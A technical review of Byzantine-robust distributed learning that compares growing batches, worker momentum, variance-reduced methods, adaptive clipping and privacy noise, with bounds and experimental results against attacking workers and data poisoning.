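For a run of T steps with η proportional to 1/(σ√T), the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen step is at most of order

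σ · √( (1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f)) / T ).

This holds for any f below n/2, and the robust rule can be run without knowing σ. In the example, the inner sum is 1/14 + 1.14 for minimum-diameter averaging, 17 times what it would be with λ = 0. Ignoring constants, the guarantee therefore requires 17 times as many steps as training with 14 workers, all honest, and about 850 times as many for the Krum variant. These are ratios of upper bounds, so the difference in actual runs may be much smaller.

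Their experiments used small batches, 25 images per worker on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, with five attackers among 15 and 25 workers respectively. With β = 0.99, the resilient rules reached about the same accuracy under all four attacks as plain averaging did without attackers. Without momentum (β = 0), the "A Little Is Enough" attack seriously reduced accuracy. So momentum can in practice provide robustness that would otherwise require much larger batches.

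The results for centred clipping suggest that a high β is not always best. Setting β = 0.99 protected the method from the "A Little Is Enough" attack but made it far worse against workers who trained on falsified labels. In some cases, it did better with β = 0.9.

### The same number of gradients in fewer exchanges

The theorem's bound on the squared gradient norm falls as 1/√T, so reaching a gradient of norm ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps. With a constant batch, the total number of gradients computed is also of order 1/ε⁴. Under the growing-batch bound derived earlier for non-convex losses, training takes about 1/ε² steps and the batch rises to about 1/ε², so the total is again of order 1/ε⁴, apart from a logarithmic factor.

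For non-convex losses, T steps with batches of order T give a squared-gradient bound of order 1/T and take on the order of T² gradients per worker. Momentum takes one gradient per step and needs T² steps to match that bound, so it takes about as many gradients. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* calls the plain large-batch remedy extremely inefficient because it compares this run with only T steps of momentum, which take T gradients but have a weaker guarantee.

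Ignoring constants, each worker must compute about 100 million gradients to bound the gradient's length by 0.01, whether it uses large batches or momentum with single-example batches. Large batches require 10,000 exchanges with the server, compared with 100 million for momentum. For participants on home internet connections, that difference could matter more than the computation.

### Variance reduction with reference batches

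Variance reduction uses the fact that an example has similar gradients at two nearby models. The best-known version is stochastic variance-reduced gradient (SVRG). *Byzantine Resilient Non-Convex SVRG with Distributed Batch Gradient Computations* (Khanduri, Bulusu et al., 2019) adapts SVRG to Byzantine workers by giving them only the large, occasional batches. The method assumes that every example's gradient is within V of the true gradient. Each epoch (here, one round of the method, not a pass through the data) goes as follows.

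1. The server sends the current model, θ_ref, to all workers.
2. Each honest worker averages the gradients of B examples and sends the result.
3. The server looks for a vector that has more than half of all the vectors within a distance of 2V√(C′/B). Here C′ = 2 log(2n/p), and p is a small probability of failure.
4. The server averages all the vectors within twice that distance of the one it found. Call the result R.
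5. The server then takes a random number of steps by itself, B on average, using one example z per step.

If too few vectors pass the filter in step 4, the server repeats the search with much wider limits that do not depend on B. In step 5, it moves the model against the vector

∇ℓ(θ; z) − ∇ℓ(θ_ref; z) + R.

The difference between the two gradients estimates how much the true gradient has changed since the start of the epoch. By smoothness, its norm is at most L‖θ − θ_ref‖, so it contains little noise while the model is close to θ_ref. The server computes these corrections from its own data, so Byzantine workers cannot alter them.

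The filter becomes stricter as B grows. With probability at least 1 − p, every honest average lies within V√(C′/B) of the true gradient, so any two honest averages lie within 2V√(C′/B) of each other. The central vector from step 3 has at least one honest neighbour and is therefore within 3V√(C′/B) of the true gradient. A false vector passes only if it is within 4V√(C′/B) of the central one, so it is at most 7V√(C′/B) from the true gradient.

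In the running example, V cannot be smaller than σ = 20. With V = 20, 16 workers and the largest p that the theorem allows, the distance in step 3 is about 21 for B = 100 and 2.4 for B = 10,000. A typical honest average is 2 from the true gradient in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The filter's distance therefore shrinks nearly as fast as the honest noise, but it stays more than ten times as large.

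Khanduri and colleagues bound the expected squared gradient norm by three terms. The first shrinks as the epochs accumulate, the second is of order V²/(nB), and the third, which comes from the attackers, is of order α²V²C′/B. Only a larger batch size B reduces the attackers' term. Reaching a gradient of length ε takes a reference batch of order (1/n + α²)/ε² and about 1/ε^(10/3) gradients per machine, fewer than the 1/ε⁴ required with momentum. The workers and the server exchange vectors only about 1/ε^(4/3) times.

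The main theorem uses a constant reference batch size B, but the proof in the appendix allows it to change between epochs. If B_t grows in proportion to the epoch number t, the proof's inequalities give noise terms that shrink roughly as 1/T over T epochs, provided the returned model comes from epoch t with probability proportional to B_t^(1/3). A growing batch can therefore be combined with variance reduction, and the user need not choose the final accuracy in advance.

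The assumptions are demanding, though. They include an upper limit V on the noise, which even normally distributed noise does not have. The server also needs examples from the same distribution as the workers' data and must do about as much computation as a worker, which rules out most federated learning.

### Corrections computed by the workers

If the server has no data, the workers have to compute the corrections too. Fedin and Gorbunov (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient*, analyse a method of this kind for a data set of m examples that every worker can read. Each worker keeps its own reference model and the full gradient at that model. At every step it draws B examples, averages the differences between their gradients at the current and reference models, adds the stored full gradient, and sends the sum. Then, with probability of about B/m, it makes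 the current model its new reference and recomputes the full gradient over the whole data set. The method is "loopless" because this random choice replaces an inner loop of preset length. Each worker computes about 3B gradients per step on average.

For strongly convex losses, their first theorem leaves an error floor in the squared distance from the minimum of

32cασ²/(Bμ²).

The floor does not depend on the learning rate, so only a larger batch lowers it. Fedin and Gorbunov believe that their method cannot avoid this in the worst case, because robust aggregation biases every update. But the proof bounds the noise by a constant times σ²/B throughout, even though the corrections become less noisy as the current and reference models approach the same minimum. A second theorem uses this drop in noise to guarantee convergence to any accuracy with a fixed batch, as long as B is at least cα/(ημ).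 The largest learning rate it permits is 1/(144L), so the batch must be at least 144cαL/μ.

With c = 1, α = 1/8 and L/μ = 100, the minimum is 1,800 examples. With ordinary gradients, the batch would have to keep growing under the same attack, so variance reduction can make a growing batch unnecessary when the data set is finite and the loss is strongly convex.

The threshold also looks far too cautious. Fedin and Gorbunov trained logistic regression models with 16 workers, three of them Byzantine, and L/μ of about 1,000. For c = 1, the theorem would require batches of 27,000 examples, more than two of their four data sets contain. Training with batches of 1% of the data, between 81 and 497 examples, still reached very high accuracy under four attacks. Even a batch of one example brought the loss to within 0.00001 of its minimum.

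Byz-VR-MARINA, which Gorbunov and colleagues published in 2023, adds each correction to the previous gradient estimate instead of returning to a fixed reference model. From time to time the workers compute full gradients, which stops errors from building up. Fedin and Gorbunov restate its guarantee under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires ‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(θ) − F*) but not convexity. Up to constants, the number of gradients each worker computes is

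(BL/μ + L√m/(μ√n) + Lm√(cα)/(μ√B) + m) · log(1/ε),

where ε is here the fraction of the initial excess loss that remains. This guarantee sets no minimum batch size, but a larger batch still helps against attackers, whose term falls as 1/√B. Balancing that term against BL/μ gives a best batch of (m√(cα)/2)^(2/3), which is about 430 for 50,000 examples, c = 1 and α = 1/8. Without attackers, the smallest batch is best, as in Yang and colleagues' analysis of momentum.

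Full passes through the data are impractical for very large data sets. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* also points out that the guarantees concern the loss on the m training examples, not on new data. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues add in *Bant* that variance-reduced methods converge only moderately well in deep learning and tend to overfit. These methods therefore have their strongest guarantees on small convex problems and are hardest to justify for large neural networks.

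### Attackers whose identity changes

Momentum and stored gradients are useful only if a worker's past messages are trustworthy. If a Byzantine worker becomes honest, its momentum still contains false gradients for roughly 1/(1 − β) steps. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* describes an attack that exploits this by switching which workers are Byzantine. Over T rounds, on the order of √T switches are enough to bias every worker's momentum at once.

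The same paper proposes a method called DynaBRO, which uses batches of random size. At each step the server draws a whole number J, equal to 1 with probability 1/2, to 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Every worker computes gradients on 2^J examples and sends three averages: over one example, over half of the examples, and over all of them. Write R_j for the result of applying a robust rule to averages over 2^j examples. The server moves the model against

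R_0 + 2^J (R_J − R_{J−1}).

If 2^J exceeds the planned number of steps T, the server uses R_0 alone.

Multiplying by 2^J cancels the probability 1/2^J of drawing that J. In expectation, the server therefore uses

R_0 + (R_1 − R_0) + (R_2 − R_1) + …

Everything cancels except the result for the largest permitted batch, which contains about T examples. When T = 1,024, workers process only about 10 examples per step on average, but the expected direction of the step is as accurate as it would be with a batch of 1,024.

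Individual steps remain noisy, with a variance of order log T times that of a small batch. A lower learning rate can average out this noise, so it is worth accepting to remove the bias. For non-convex losses, the guarantee matches that of momentum up to logarithmic factors, and each worker computes about T log T gradients.

Neither DynaBRO nor a growing batch carries gradients over from one step to the next, so it does not matter if the Byzantine set changes between steps. Karimireddy and colleagues observe that when the set can change every round, their lower bound applies to every method, including momentum. But that bound assumes a fixed amount of noise per round, and both DynaBRO and a growing batch avoid the bound by processing more examples within a round.

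Workers may also turn Byzantine partway through a step, for example when some of their examples are poisoned. To handle this, DynaBRO compares R_J with R_{J−1} and discards the correction if they differ by more than noise from honest workers would explain. With this filter, DynaBRO keeps its convergence rate as long as at most order √T steps contain such a change. The filter requires an upper limit V on the noise, as does Khanduri and colleagues' method.

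In one experiment on MNIST, eight of the 17 workers were Byzantine at any one time, and the Byzantine group changed at fixed intervals. All methods computed the same total number of gradients. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the group changed every 100 rounds, while β = 0.9 still did well with changes every 20 rounds. DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable even with changes every five rounds. On CIFAR-10, momentum with β = 0.9 was slightly better than DynaBRO when few workers were Byzantine at any one time, and much worse when many were. These tests did not use the filter, so they are evidence only for the random batch sizes.

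To handle changing attackers, Molodtsov and colleagues have the server weight each worker's gradient by how much it lowers the loss on a small trusted data set. In theory, the method needs only one honest worker, but it depends on the server having suitable data.

### New momentum methods from 2026

In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, Li, Liu and Yi (2026) propose Byz-DM21, which applies momentum twice. Each worker keeps a running average of its gradients and a second running average of the first. To save communication, it sends only the largest entries of the change since its last message. The method needs neither large batches nor full gradients.

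When β is close to 1, the second average halves the noise variance but doubles the average age of the gradients. Raising β in single momentum has much the same effect. Double momentum with β = 0.9 cuts the variance 38-fold with an average age of 18 steps, while single momentum with β = 0.95 cuts it 39-fold with an average age of 19. The second average therefore appears to add little for robust aggregation alone. Its proven benefit is to reduce the effect of errors from compressing the messages.

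A second version, Byz-VR-DM21, adds a correction that removes the lag from the first running average. With z_t as the example drawn at step t, the average becomes

v_t = ∇ℓ(θ_t; z_t) + β(v_{t−1} − ∇ℓ(θ_{t−1}; z_t)).

The worker evaluates the new example at both the current and the previous model and uses the difference to update its old average. This doubles the computation per example but reduces the number of steps needed to reach a gradient of length ε from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε³. It also requires every example's loss to be smooth, not just the average loss. Karimireddy and colleagues had already combined this type of correction with robust aggregation, but without compression.

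Li and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine. The variance of the honest workers' messages stayed low even after convergence. Byz-VR-MARINA converged quickly in the same tests, but its loss fluctuated strongly under attack.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* combines worker momentum with the Muon optimiser, which turns the aggregated momentum of each weight matrix into a step of fixed size. In its bound, momentum scales the noise variance by the same factor of (1 − β)/(1 + β). Momentum does not reduce differences between honest workers' true gradients, so heterogeneous data still leave an error floor.

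On CIFAR-10 with five Byzantine workers out of 25, an 18-layer network trained with Muon reached 74.0% accuracy under an attack that adapts to the defence, while the next best optimiser reached 41.3%. All the optimisers used worker momentum with β = 0.9 and the same robust rule, so momentum cannot explain the gap. Muon also reached 88.0% without attackers, against 54.3% for the next best. Much of its lead therefore comes from training faster in the 500 rounds allowed.

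In a fairer comparison, Muon and a simpler optimiser with normalised steps started from the same trained model. Muon lost 1.9 percentage points less under an attack that reversed the gradient's sign and 0.8 points less under another attack, though the second difference could be chance. The choice of optimiser therefore seems to matter for robustness, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

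### Comparing and combining the methods

The table gives orders of magnitude for identically distributed data, without constants or logarithmic factors. The last column is the number of gradients each honest worker computes to reach a gradient of length ε.

| Method | Extra computation | Memory between steps | Main assumptions | Gradients per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing batch | More examples at each step | None | Bounded variance | 1/ε⁴, in 1/ε² exchanges |
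| Worker momentum | None | One vector per worker | Fixed Byzantine set | 1/ε⁴, in 1/ε⁴ exchanges |
| SVRG with reference batches | Server works as much as a worker | None at the workers | Noise never exceeds V; server has data | 1/ε^(10/3), in 1/ε^(4/3) exchanges |
| Loopless SVRG | Two gradients per example, some full passes | Reference model and its gradient | Strong convexity; finite shared data; large enough batch | log(1/ε) |
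| Byz-VR-MARINA | Two gradients per example, some full passes | Previous model and gradient estimate | Finite data | 1/ε², or log(1/ε) under Polyak–Łojasiewicz |
| DynaBRO | About log₂ T examples per step | None | Noise never exceeds V, if identities change within a step | 1/ε⁴ |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | Two gradients per example | Two averages, previous model, last message | Fixed Byzantine set; every example's loss smooth | 1/ε³ |
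| Byzantine-robust Muon | Server processes each weight matrix | One vector per worker | Fixed Byzantine set | 1/ε⁴ |

Variance reduction has better exponents, but the constants could outweigh this advantage at realistic accuracies. The entries for finite data also omit factors that grow with the size of the data set.

Momentum and larger batches combine easily because their effects on the noise variance multiply. When the true gradient is 0.1, each worker in the running example needs 160,000 examples without momentum, about 8,400 with β = 0.9, and about 800 with β = 0.99. Yang and colleagues' experiments support the combination, since larger batches improved accuracy under attack even though all the runs already used momentum.

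Lag limits how much momentum can reduce variance. By Farhadkhani and colleagues' formula, β = 0.99 requires a learning rate of about 0.0008/L. A defender who wants larger steps has to accept a lower β and compensate with a larger batch. One reasonable plan is to choose the highest β that the learning rate allows and then increase the batch size as the gradient shrinks.

This plan assumes that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout training. If they may change often, a growing batch without momentum is safer, and DynaBRO reduces bias by a similar amount with fewer examples per step. It is an open question whether a filter like DynaBRO's could also protect momentum from changing attackers.

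## Errors that a larger batch does not remove

Larger batches, momentum and variance reduction all reduce the random differences between honest workers' gradients. These gradients can also differ because the workers hold different data, and averaging over more of each worker's data does not remove that difference. The noise that workers add for privacy does shrink as the batch grows, but for a large model the batch needed to make it small enough is often impractically large.

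### Two parts of the honest spread

When data are heterogeneous, the true gradients ∇F_i and ∇F_j of two honest workers no longer cancel in the difference between their vectors. The earlier bound of 2σ²/B on the expected squared distance therefore gains a second term:

E‖g_i − g_j‖² ≤ ‖∇F_i − ∇F_j‖² + 2σ²/B ≤ K² + 2σ²/B.

The table uses σ = 20, as in the running example, and K = 3.

| Batch size | Sampling noise, 2σ²/B | Difference in data, K² | Typical distance |
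|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 9 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 8 | 9 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 9 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 9 | 3.0 |

The two parts are equal at B = 2σ²/K², which is about 89 examples here. Once the batch is ten times that size, increasing it further, even without limit, would bring honest gradients less than 5% closer together. When the true gradient is 0.1, the ratio condition with κ = 2 requires 160,000 examples per worker, and with these data nearly all of them would be wasted. LEARN's floor of C²K² is an example of the same limit.

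*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a version of the earlier example in which honest workers send +1 or −1 and the median is far from the mean. In this version, each worker holds one fixed number instead of drawing at random, so it sends the same number however large its batch, and the median gets no closer to 0.

Two tests used handwritten digits. The first had 20 honest workers, no attackers, and classes of decreasing size. The second had 25 workers, including five Byzantine workers that all copied one honest worker's messages. This "mimic" attack over-represents that worker's data, and no filter can detect the copies as false because they are genuine gradients. The table gives test accuracy.

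| Rule | No attack, identical data | No attack, heterogeneous | Mimic, identical data | Mimic, heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% | 93.16% | 91.53% |

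Karimireddy and colleagues say that a larger batch easily fixes such failures when workers hold identical data, but that accuracy still drops a lot when workers hold different classes.

A later experiment by Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, separates the two causes. They trained a small network on the same digits with 17 honest workers. With a batch of 64 and very different data across workers, the robust rules did visibly worse than plain averaging, and momentum made almost no difference. Momentum did bring them close to plain averaging when the batch was 1 and the workers' data were similar.

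### Lower bounds for heterogeneous data

The theory measures heterogeneity by an average instead of a maximum. Let F be the average of the honest workers' losses, and suppose that

(1/(n − f)) Σ_i ‖∇F_i(θ) − ∇F(θ)‖² ≤ G² for every θ, summing over honest workers.

Since the average squared distance between pairs is twice the average squared distance from the mean, G² is at most K²/2. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) states that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below order (f/n)G² on every problem that satisfies this assumption. The limit holds even if the workers use exact gradients, so it applies at any batch size.

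The assumption is too strict even for some very simple problems. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two honest workers who fit the slope θ of a line through the origin by least squares. One holds the point (1, 0), so its gradient is θ. The other holds (0, 1), so its gradient is always 0. The average squared distance of these gradients from their mean is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ does, so no constant G² can bound it.

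They therefore allow the disagreement to grow with the gradient:

(1/(n − f)) Σ_i ‖∇F_i − ∇F‖² ≤ G² + γ²‖∇F‖².

This condition is known as (G,B)-dissimilarity. Its B is unrelated to batch size, so γ replaces it here. In the two-point example, the mean gradient is θ/2, and the condition holds exactly with G = 0 and γ = 1.

Under the weaker assumption, an algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient no smaller than

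¼ · f/(n − (2 + γ²)f) · G².

This is a gradient of length 0.43 for γ = 0 and 0.75 for γ = 2 when two of 16 workers are Byzantine and G² = 4.5, the highest value that K = 3 permits. These are worst cases over all such problems, so an easier problem may allow a smaller gradient.

To include sampling noise, let φ be a rule's robustness coefficient (the papers write κ, which already has another meaning here). The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most φ times the average squared distance of the honest vectors from that average. No rule can have φ below f/(n − 2f). For SGD without momentum, Ruan and colleagues prove an error floor of order

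φ(σ²/B + G²)/(1 − φγ²),

and lower bounds that match both parts, provided φγ² is below 1. A larger batch lowers the σ² part and momentum removes it, but neither changes the G² part.

Some of the disagreement that this formula attributes to γ may be sampling noise. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson et al., 2026) studies linear regression in which each worker has its own true coefficients θ_i*. Each worker's gradient is proportional to the error θ − θ_i* multiplied by the covariance of the inputs in its batch, so chance variation in that covariance distorts the gradient more when the model is further from the solution. This variation produces a γ²-like term that falls as 1/B, but the differences between the workers' coefficients remain.

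Their result depends on every worker having the same input covariance and drawing fresh examples at each step. In the two-point example, the workers' inputs are 1 and 0, so their losses have different curvatures and γ stays at 1 for any batch size.

### Mixing vectors before aggregation

The server can reduce the spread among honest workers' vectors before applying an aggregation rule, even if that spread cannot be reduced at its source. Bucketing, from Karimireddy and colleagues, shuffles the vectors, averages them in groups of s, and applies the rule to the averages. This divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s. But one false vector corrupts its group's average, so the Byzantine share can also rise by a factor of s. With 5% attackers and s = 4, up to 20% of the averages may be corrupted.

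Nearest neighbour mixing, which Yang and colleagues tested, averages each vector with its nearest neighbours, n − f vectors in all, instead of grouping vectors at random. Allouah and colleagues prove that this lowers φ for Krum and the two medians from a constant to order f/n when attackers are well under half of the workers, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The bound still contains G², so a better rule reduces the remaining error but does not eliminate it.

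### Adaptive clipping

Many experiments also clip gradients before aggregation, shortening any that exceed a fixed length. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) proves that clipping with a fixed threshold makes an aggregation rule lose its robustness guarantee. Suppose that all honest workers send the same vector of length 10 and the threshold is 2. The honest vectors have no spread, so a robust rule must return that vector exactly, but clipping has already cut it to a fifth of its length.

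Their alternative, Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), sets the threshold from the vectors received at each step.

1. Sort the n vectors by length.
2. Compute k = 2(f/n)(n − f), rounded down.
3. Shorten the k longest vectors to the length of the next longest.

With 16 workers and f = 2, k is 3. Since k is never less than f, at least one of the k + 1 longest vectors is honest, so the threshold cannot exceed the length of the longest honest gradient. ARC adds at most 2f/(n − 2f) to φ, which at worst triples it.

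The measured gains are large. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 17 workers, one of them Byzantine. Each figure is the best accuracy reached during training under the most damaging of five attacks. Every run used nearest neighbour mixing.

| Rule and data | Without clipping | With ARC | No attackers, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, heterogeneous | 51.6% | 67.8% | 76.5% |
| Geometric median, heterogeneous | 41.2% | 67.0% | 76.5% |
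| Trimmed mean, more heterogeneous | 40.7% | 60.5% | 70% |
| Geometric median, more heterogeneous | 16.0% | 60.0% | 70% |

On handwritten digits, with one attacker and ten honest workers whose data differed extremely, ARC raised the worst-case accuracy from about 15% to over 85%. Fixed thresholds performed inconsistently. A threshold of 2 was the best of those tried on very heterogeneous data with three attackers among 15 workers, but accuracy with that threshold fell below 50% when there were four attackers.

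ARC can beat the lower bound because that bound allows any starting point. If the honest gradients are small at the start, ARC limits how far attackers can push the model. When Allouah and colleagues multiplied the initial parameters by five, the advantage disappeared and accuracy dropped to around 10% with or without ARC.

The experiments are better evidence for ARC than the theorem, which does not explain the gains in groups this small. The theorem guarantees an improvement only when f is just below the largest number of attackers that the problem tolerates, and for 11 workers that range is less than 0.01 wide.

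### Noise added for privacy

Gradients can reveal training examples, so workers who do not trust the server with their data may add random noise to what they send. The usual standard is differential privacy, which requires that replacing one example in a batch changes the probability of any set of messages by at most a factor of e^(ε_p), apart from a small allowance δ_p. Smaller values of ε_p and δ_p mean stronger privacy.

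Guerraoui and colleagues, whose general form of the ratio condition appeared earlier, worked out what this noise does to robustness. Suppose that no example's gradient is longer than g_max, which clipping can ensure. Replacing one of B examples then moves the worker's average by at most 2g_max/B. To hide a change of that size, the worker adds normally distributed noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation

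s = 2g_max √(2 ln(1.25/δ_p)) / (Bε_p).

Each of the d coordinates contributes s² to the expected squared length of the noise, which is therefore

ds² = 8g_max² ln(1.25/δ_p) · d/(B²ε_p²).

The variance of the privacy noise falls as 1/B², faster than that of sampling noise, because each example has less influence on a larger average. But the variance is also proportional to d, the number of parameters. This is a problem for large models because clipping limits the gradient's length to g_max regardless of d.

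The ratio condition now reads

κ√(σ²/B + ds²) ≤ ‖∇F(θ)‖.

In the most favourable case there is no sampling noise and the true gradient has its maximum length g_max. Even then the condition requires

B ≥ κ√(8d ln(1.25/δ_p)) / ε_p.

For the coordinate-wise median, κ is √(n − f), and for Krum it is larger. Since fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, κ is at least of order √n, and B must be at least of order √(nd). Guerraoui and colleagues find the same requirement for two other rules, Bulyan and Meamed.

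For a model with one million parameters and 16 workers, √(nd) is 4,000, and the constants raise the required batch size further. With two attackers, δ_p of one in a million and ε_p close to 1, which is the weakest privacy the formula covers, the median needs about 40,000 examples per worker per step. With ε_p = 0.2, it needs about 200,000. Minimum-diameter averaging, with the factor √8·f/(n − f) that Guerraoui and colleagues use, needs about 4,300 when ε_p is close to 1. These batch sizes are inversely proportional to the size of the true gradient, so they are ten times as large once it has fallen to a tenth of g_max.

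Guerraoui and colleagues trained a 69-parameter model to recognise phishing websites, using minimum-diameter averaging and 11 workers, five of them Byzantine. With 50 examples per worker, training worked despite either attacks or privacy noise alone, but the two together did noticeable damage. With 500, it worked despite both together. With 10, privacy noise hampered training even without an attack.

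### Training when the ratio condition fails

A follow-up by Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, shows that with privacy noise no rule can meet the ratio condition everywhere, because the true gradient goes to zero near a minimum and the added noise does not. The paper relaxes the condition to hold only where the gradient is longer than some threshold, and proves that training brings the gradient's length down to about that threshold, which is lower with a larger batch.

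They then made 2,295 training runs on small pictures of clothing, using a network of 79,510 parameters, 15 workers, and batch sizes from 25 to 1,500 per worker. Without attackers, private training reached close to 80% accuracy at most batch sizes. In the harder settings with attackers, training needed a batch of at least 1,000 examples per worker to match the accuracy that private training without attackers reached with about 50. For this network √(nd) is about 1,100, but it is close to the measured 1,000 partly by luck, since the expression leaves out the constants.

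Under the strongest threat, with six attackers using "A Little Is Enough" and ε_p = 0.05, accuracy stayed well below 60% even with a batch size of 1,500. With three attackers using the weaker "Fall of Empires" attack and ε_p = 0.2, all the aggregation rules performed about equally well, and tuning the batch size made little difference.

Some runs reached reasonable accuracy while violating even the relaxed condition. Guerraoui and colleagues reply that the condition is only sufficient, and that known attacks may be weaker than the worst possible one. So although the proof requires batch sizes in the tens of thousands, training may work with far smaller ones. Privacy would still add error under a sharper analysis, since *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) proves a lower bound on the error of any distributed algorithm that is both private and robust.

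Privacy is also hard to protect under the strongest threat models. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out that Byzantine workers who know the honest workers' random seeds can reconstruct the privacy noise and subtract it.

### The limit on the number of attackers

Robust aggregation needs an honest majority even when every honest gradient is exact, so no batch size moves this limit.

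With heterogeneous data the limit can be lower. The bound in *Robust Distributed Learning* requires

f/n < 1/(2 + γ²),

which is a half for γ = 0, a third for γ = 1 and a sixth for γ = 2. In the proof, f workers have steep losses with a minimum at one point, f others have equally steep losses with a minimum elsewhere, and the remaining n − 2f have nearly flat losses. Either steep group could be the liars. The flat workers are honest in both cases, but their gradients are too weak to settle the matter, and the model ends up far from the right answer in at least one case.

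Allouah and colleagues tested for this effect with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single handwritten digit, and one to nine attackers who reversed their gradients. Workers used all their data at every step, so the batch could not be made larger. Four aggregation rules, all combined with nearest neighbour mixing, failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of the workers. That limit corresponds to γ² = 2, but the experiment covered only one attack on one task.

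If the honest gradients are small at the start, ARC can raise the limit on the fraction of Byzantine workers back towards a half, but not beyond it. Individual rules can fail at a smaller fraction, as Krum did at every batch size against "Fall of Empires" with three attackers among eight workers.

### Attackers who poison their own data

A worker can also follow the protocol but use false data, for example by changing the labels on its images. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) distinguishes this data poisoning from gradient attacks by whether the system lets workers compute the gradients. Poisoning seems milder because the attacker can send only gradients that some data set would produce.

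That restriction may offer very little protection. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that data poisoning can reproduce every gradient attack in personalised federated learning, where each user has their own model, provided the system reliably learns from users' data. In that setting, impossibility results about Byzantine workers also apply to poisoned data. The theorem does not cover every system in which workers send gradients of one shared model.

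A larger batch reduces the noise in a poisoned worker's gradient but not the bias caused by the poisoned data. Whether this helps the server depends on how much the honest workers' data differ. In the running example, suppose that poisoning shifts a worker's true gradient by 0.5. At B = 100, each honest gradient has noise of 2, which hides the shift. At B = 10,000, the noise is 0.2, and a robust rule has a fair chance of limiting the shift if the honest workers have identical data. If their true gradients differ by up to 3, however, the poisoned worker resembles an honest one with unusual data at every batch size. And if the same false examples have reached all the workers, for instance through a shared public source, their gradients agree and no aggregation rule can help.

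The experiments mostly concern false labels. Ruan and colleagues tested label flipping, among other attacks, on heterogeneous data, with four Byzantine workers out of 17 and batches of one to four examples. Momentum improved the results, but they were still worse than those of a run that averaged only the honest workers. In the clipping experiments, a fixed threshold of 2 worked well against reversed gradients, but training collapsed under label flipping.

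*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) finds that, under label poisoning, the plain average does better than robust rules when workers' data differ. This is likely because false labels produce gradients of ordinary size, which averaging dilutes, while a robust rule may discard gradients from honest workers with rare data. The paper also notes that other forms of data poisoning may be worse, so the result does not justify using the plain average in general. No published study appears to have tested the effect of raising only the batch size when data are poisoned.
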